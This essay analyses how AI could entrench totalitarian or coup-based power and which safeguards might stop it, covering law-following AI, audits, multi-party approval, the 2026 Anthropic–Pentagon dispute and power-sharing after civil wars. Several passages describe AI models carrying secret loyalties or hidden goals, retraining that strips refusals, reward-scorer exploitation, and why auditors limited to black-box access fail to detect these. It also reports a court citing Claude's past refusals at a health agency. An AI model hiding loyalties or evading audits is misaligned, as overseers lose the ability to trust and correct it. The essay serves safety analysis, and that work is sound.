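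No observation could confirm that a regime is permanent, since it might always fall the following year. The case for permanence therefore has to rest on theory, and some of its advocates admit that the theory is thin. The writer Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called this one of the weakest points in his argument and described his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail about how goals could be stored and enforced, but it gives less detail on how anyone would get into a position to do this.

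80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also distinguishes long-lasting totalitarianism from the perpetual kind, which it considers much less likely. That seems right. There are already reasons to expect AI to help some regimes last longer. A regime that lasted many centuries would need AI that is obedient and able to do nearly everything, and probably a world without serious rivals. A permanent one would also need its risk of collapse to keep shrinking.

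### How bad would it be?

Caplan suggests that eternal totalitarianism might be worse than human extinction. 80,000 Hours also expects great harm, partly because people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits and partly because a ruler who can't lose power has no reason to keep his promises. Even a kind ruler might do lasting damage by making his own moral views permanent. For example, slavery might still be legal everywhere if the Romans had been able to do this.

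80,000 Hours describes a more hopeful view, though it doesn't find it very persuasive. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race against, so it could take more care over safety. A single world power would have no rival to fight a great war with, and could keep biological weapons away from everyone else. AI might also make people so productive that a ruler could give everybody a comfortable life while giving up little himself. And since dictators repress people largely to protect their own position, one who was completely secure might not bother.

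The argument about security has some force, but Mao had no serious rival when he began the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people. Caplan sees a mixed record on other dangers. Totalitarian governments are good at mobilising resources against a threat they take seriously, as when Stalin built an atomic bomb very quickly, but they are bad at noticing threats that nobody dares to mention. A concentrated regime might therefore prevent a war or an epidemic it had planned for, but fail to prevent a disaster it hadn't anticipated.

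The struggle to become the single ruler could also cause the war or the reckless AI development that his rule was supposed to prevent. 80,000 Hours argues that countries could instead reduce these dangers through regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards. Some of these measures carry their own risks. 80,000 Hours warns that an international body with enough power to stop the misuse of dangerous technology would give people a reason to try to seize control of it, and Caplan feared that exaggerated predictions of doom would become the excuse for a world government.

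Bostrom is more open to a single world authority than Caplan is. Such an authority could end arms races and solve problems that separate countries can't, and Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that if it later turned totalitarian, there would be no free country left to flee to or learn from. They disagree mainly about whether people could keep such a government accountable. If they could, it might handle some dangers better than the present world does, but otherwise its behaviour would depend on whoever controlled it, and a bad choice might be impossible to undo.

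## What could stop a winner from consolidating

It is best to limit a winner's power before he wins, while courts, auditors and rival commanders can still act against him. Afterwards he may control all of them. A few winners limit their own power, as José Figueres did when he abolished Costa Rica's army, but this is too rare to rely on. The main test of a safeguard is therefore who would enforce it once the winner controls the police and the courts.

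### Before a conflict

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally and will break the law for him. The threat of prison deters human accomplices but not machines, so O'Keefe and his co-authors would place legal duties directly on AI agents. They think this matters most in government, where human officials can now refuse an unlawful order.

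This safeguard doesn't need a judge or a police officer to be present, because the system refuses as soon as it receives the order. Its weak point is that technical staff at AI companies routinely give models extra training, which Davidson and colleagues warn could remove the refusals. They recommend splitting the work so that one team writes the rules, another turns them into training data and another trains the model. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from all the numbers that make it up, which would no longer match if someone tampered with the model. But a fingerprint can't reveal a secret loyalty that was there from the start, and it helps only if someone with authority acts on a mismatch. A winner could also change the law the model follows without altering the model itself.

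Auditors could look for secret loyalties before anyone deploys a system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Auditors evidently need the deeper access, which the researchers gave the three teams because they wanted to test them. An executive with something to hide would try to withhold that access, and a victorious ruler could choose auditors who wouldn't look for secret loyalties.

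Governments could also require several people to approve an AI system's most dangerous actions, much as two officers have to act together to launch a nuclear missile. Davidson and colleagues suggest that military AI should need the consent of several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges. If three officials each had a one in four chance of going along with an unlawful order and decided independently, all three would approve it only one time in 64. But officials appointed by the same ruler are unlikely to decide independently, and if all three are loyalists, requiring three approvals gives little more protection than requiring one.

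Dividing critical systems among several suppliers helps protect the constitution from a coup, provided that the suppliers don't all build on one developer's model. Davidson and colleagues add that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to carry out a coup. But a winner could cancel the contracts of any supplier he distrusted.

Wider access to strong models would give legislators, judges and opposition parties advice as good as the ruler's, but it could also help terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues argue that the right amount of sharing therefore depends on the capability. They would share strategic advice widely, but give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research without making it public. AI companies would share their research tools with employees and auditors, so that they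 would have the means to detect any secret loyalties built into AI models.

This is a sensible answer, but it assumes developers can separate these capabilities. A general model that is good at strategy may also be good at hacking, in which case the developer has to rely on it to refuse dangerous requests. Wider access might survive a victory better than the other safeguards because a government can't recall models people have already downloaded, though it could still seize the data centres needed to run them on a large scale.

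### What developers and governments have promised

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, forbids its Claude models from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by considering whether the person is using a fair process, remains accountable to bodies such as courts, and is acting openly. The rules cover Anthropic's general models but not necessarily those it builds for specialised uses, and an army might well want one of those. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

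In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could look for secret loyalties if the companies let them see the training data.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said he would name someone to supervise it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

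Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and has protected employees who report them. But the state defines a catastrophe largely by deaths and financial damage, so a plan to rig a government's AI might not count.

Most of these promises depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup with AI. The companies wrote their own rules and can rewrite them, and a president will choose the accord's supervisor.

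### During a conflict: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether a supplier can hold a government to limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what surveillance AI would make possible.

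On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said that the department had many other vendors and that they would never have a veto over it. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

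Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger.

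On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority did not require malicious intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused some requests at a government health agency in 2025. That agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The majority also decided that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public criticism.

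War made the court more willing to defer to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in September the court excused the department's failure to hear from Anthropic before the designation, partly because war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

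The case was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

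The dispute shows how weak a contract can be as a safeguard. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two limits or directly see how the department used Claude, so the department could have broken the terms without the company knowing. Davidson and colleagues had hoped contracts would be hard to remove because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. That proved true, but the government could punish the supplier and look for another. Even the court that sided with Anthropic said the department was free to choose its vendors, so a complete victory for the company would not oblige the department to accept the limits.

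The appeals court's ruling may also make law-following AI harder to sell to an army. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. A developer that trains its models to refuse unlawful orders could face the same objection. A court might treat such refusals differently, because the department in this case was asking only for lawful uses, but no judge has had to decide that question yet.

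Anthropic did have some bargaining power. The department kept negotiating after announcing the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. But a company with a big enough lead to resist a government is also one of the dangers the other safeguards are meant to prevent.

### Who decides what is lawful

Trump objected to Anthropic's terms on the grounds that the commander-in-chief, not a company, should decide how the military fights. There is a serious democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If a developer trains the army's AI to refuse unlawful orders, the developer's reading of the law binds the army. A dishonest developer could also write rules that favoured one side in a political crisis.

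Defenders of refusal rules can reply that a company that declines to help is not commanding the army. Legislators could also write the rules, and developers could show the rules to outsiders. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share the full rules with several independent groups and publish a redacted version. These replies work well for clear cases, such as an order to arrest the members of parliament, but less well when two officials both claim to be the lawful president.

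Giving a government agency the job of overseeing AI is itself risky because whoever controls the agency gains power over every developer. The Anthropic case is some evidence of this. Officials took powers meant to protect military systems from sabotage and used them against an American company that had rejected a contract term, and one court found that they did so to punish criticism. Davidson and colleagues would divide oversight among the executive, legislators from all the main parties, and independent auditors. They would also avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks made it necessary. Divided oversight is slower, and a government at war will be tempted to do without it.

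### Sharing an army after a civil war

If neither side has won a civil war outright, a peace settlement can prevent both from consolidating power. But the sides have to disarm or merge their forces, and whichever does so first is vulnerable to attack. Barbara Walter argues in *Committing to Peace* (2002) that fear of such an attack causes many settlements to fail even when the parties agree on terms, and that they are more likely to carry out a deal if an outside power guarantees their safety.

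Under shared command, former enemies divide the senior posts, so neither side can direct the whole army alone. Army integration goes further and mixes their soldiers in the same units. An outside guarantee usually means foreign troops who can punish whichever side cheats.

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998 in *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003). They looked for four kinds of power-sharing between the former enemies: political (such as cabinet posts), military, territorial (self-government for a region) and economic. The more kinds a settlement included, the more likely peace was to last. In earlier work with Donald Rothchild, they had found that regional autonomy and outside security guarantees were each associated with lasting peace. Hoddie and Hartzell also studied 16 settlements from 1980 to 1996 and found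 that peace was much more likely to hold where the parties fully carried out the military terms.

Enemies who already trust each other may agree to share more power and be more likely to keep their promises, so power-sharing provisions may not be the only reason peace lasts. The kind of provision also seems to matter. Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson found in 2008 that peace was more likely to last when the parties carried out military and territorial provisions, but not when they carried out only political ones. This makes sense, because a minister with no troops or territory can do little if the president dismisses him.

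Burundi's settlement worked for about a decade. Under the Arusha agreement of 2000 and later deals, no ethnic group could hold more than half the posts in the security forces, and rebels joined the army. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza, a former rebel leader, sought a third term that his opponents considered illegal. After a failed coup by some officers, his government purged many officers from the old army. That December the African Union authorised a force of 5,000 to protect civilians. Nkurunziza refused to let it in, and the following month the Union's leaders decided not to send it without his consent.

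An outside guarantee of a peace agreement depends on foreign governments being willing to use force. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia after the peace agreement of 1995, and none of the local armies could challenge them. The United Nations sent only a few hundred military observers to Angola in 1991, and the rebels returned to war the next year after losing an election. It sent several thousand troops to Mozambique after the peace agreement there, and the peace held for about twenty years. The size of the missions can't explain the whole difference, because Angola's rebels, unlike Mozambique's, could pay for a war with diamonds.

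### After a victory

A faction that has won outright has much less reason to accept any of these limits. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose for AI, and 80,000 Hours shares the concern. But Davidson and colleagues argue that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. They add that powerful people have a reason to support limits now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power.

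These are good reasons to adopt safeguards early, but they apply less to the winner of a war, who has already shown that he will take great risks for power and knows that the limits would restrain him. By then, those best placed to enforce limits on him are the groups he doesn't control, such as foreign governments, overseas suppliers of chips and software, and any armed group that has kept its own commanders.

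Sharing an army may also protect the weaker side less once AI does much of the fighting. Former rebels in an integrated army remember which side they fought for, and their new commander can't easily change their loyalties. But whoever controls the training of an AI force could secretly change whose orders it follows. The weaker side would therefore need to share control of the force's training and maintenance, or have foreign inspectors with access to both.
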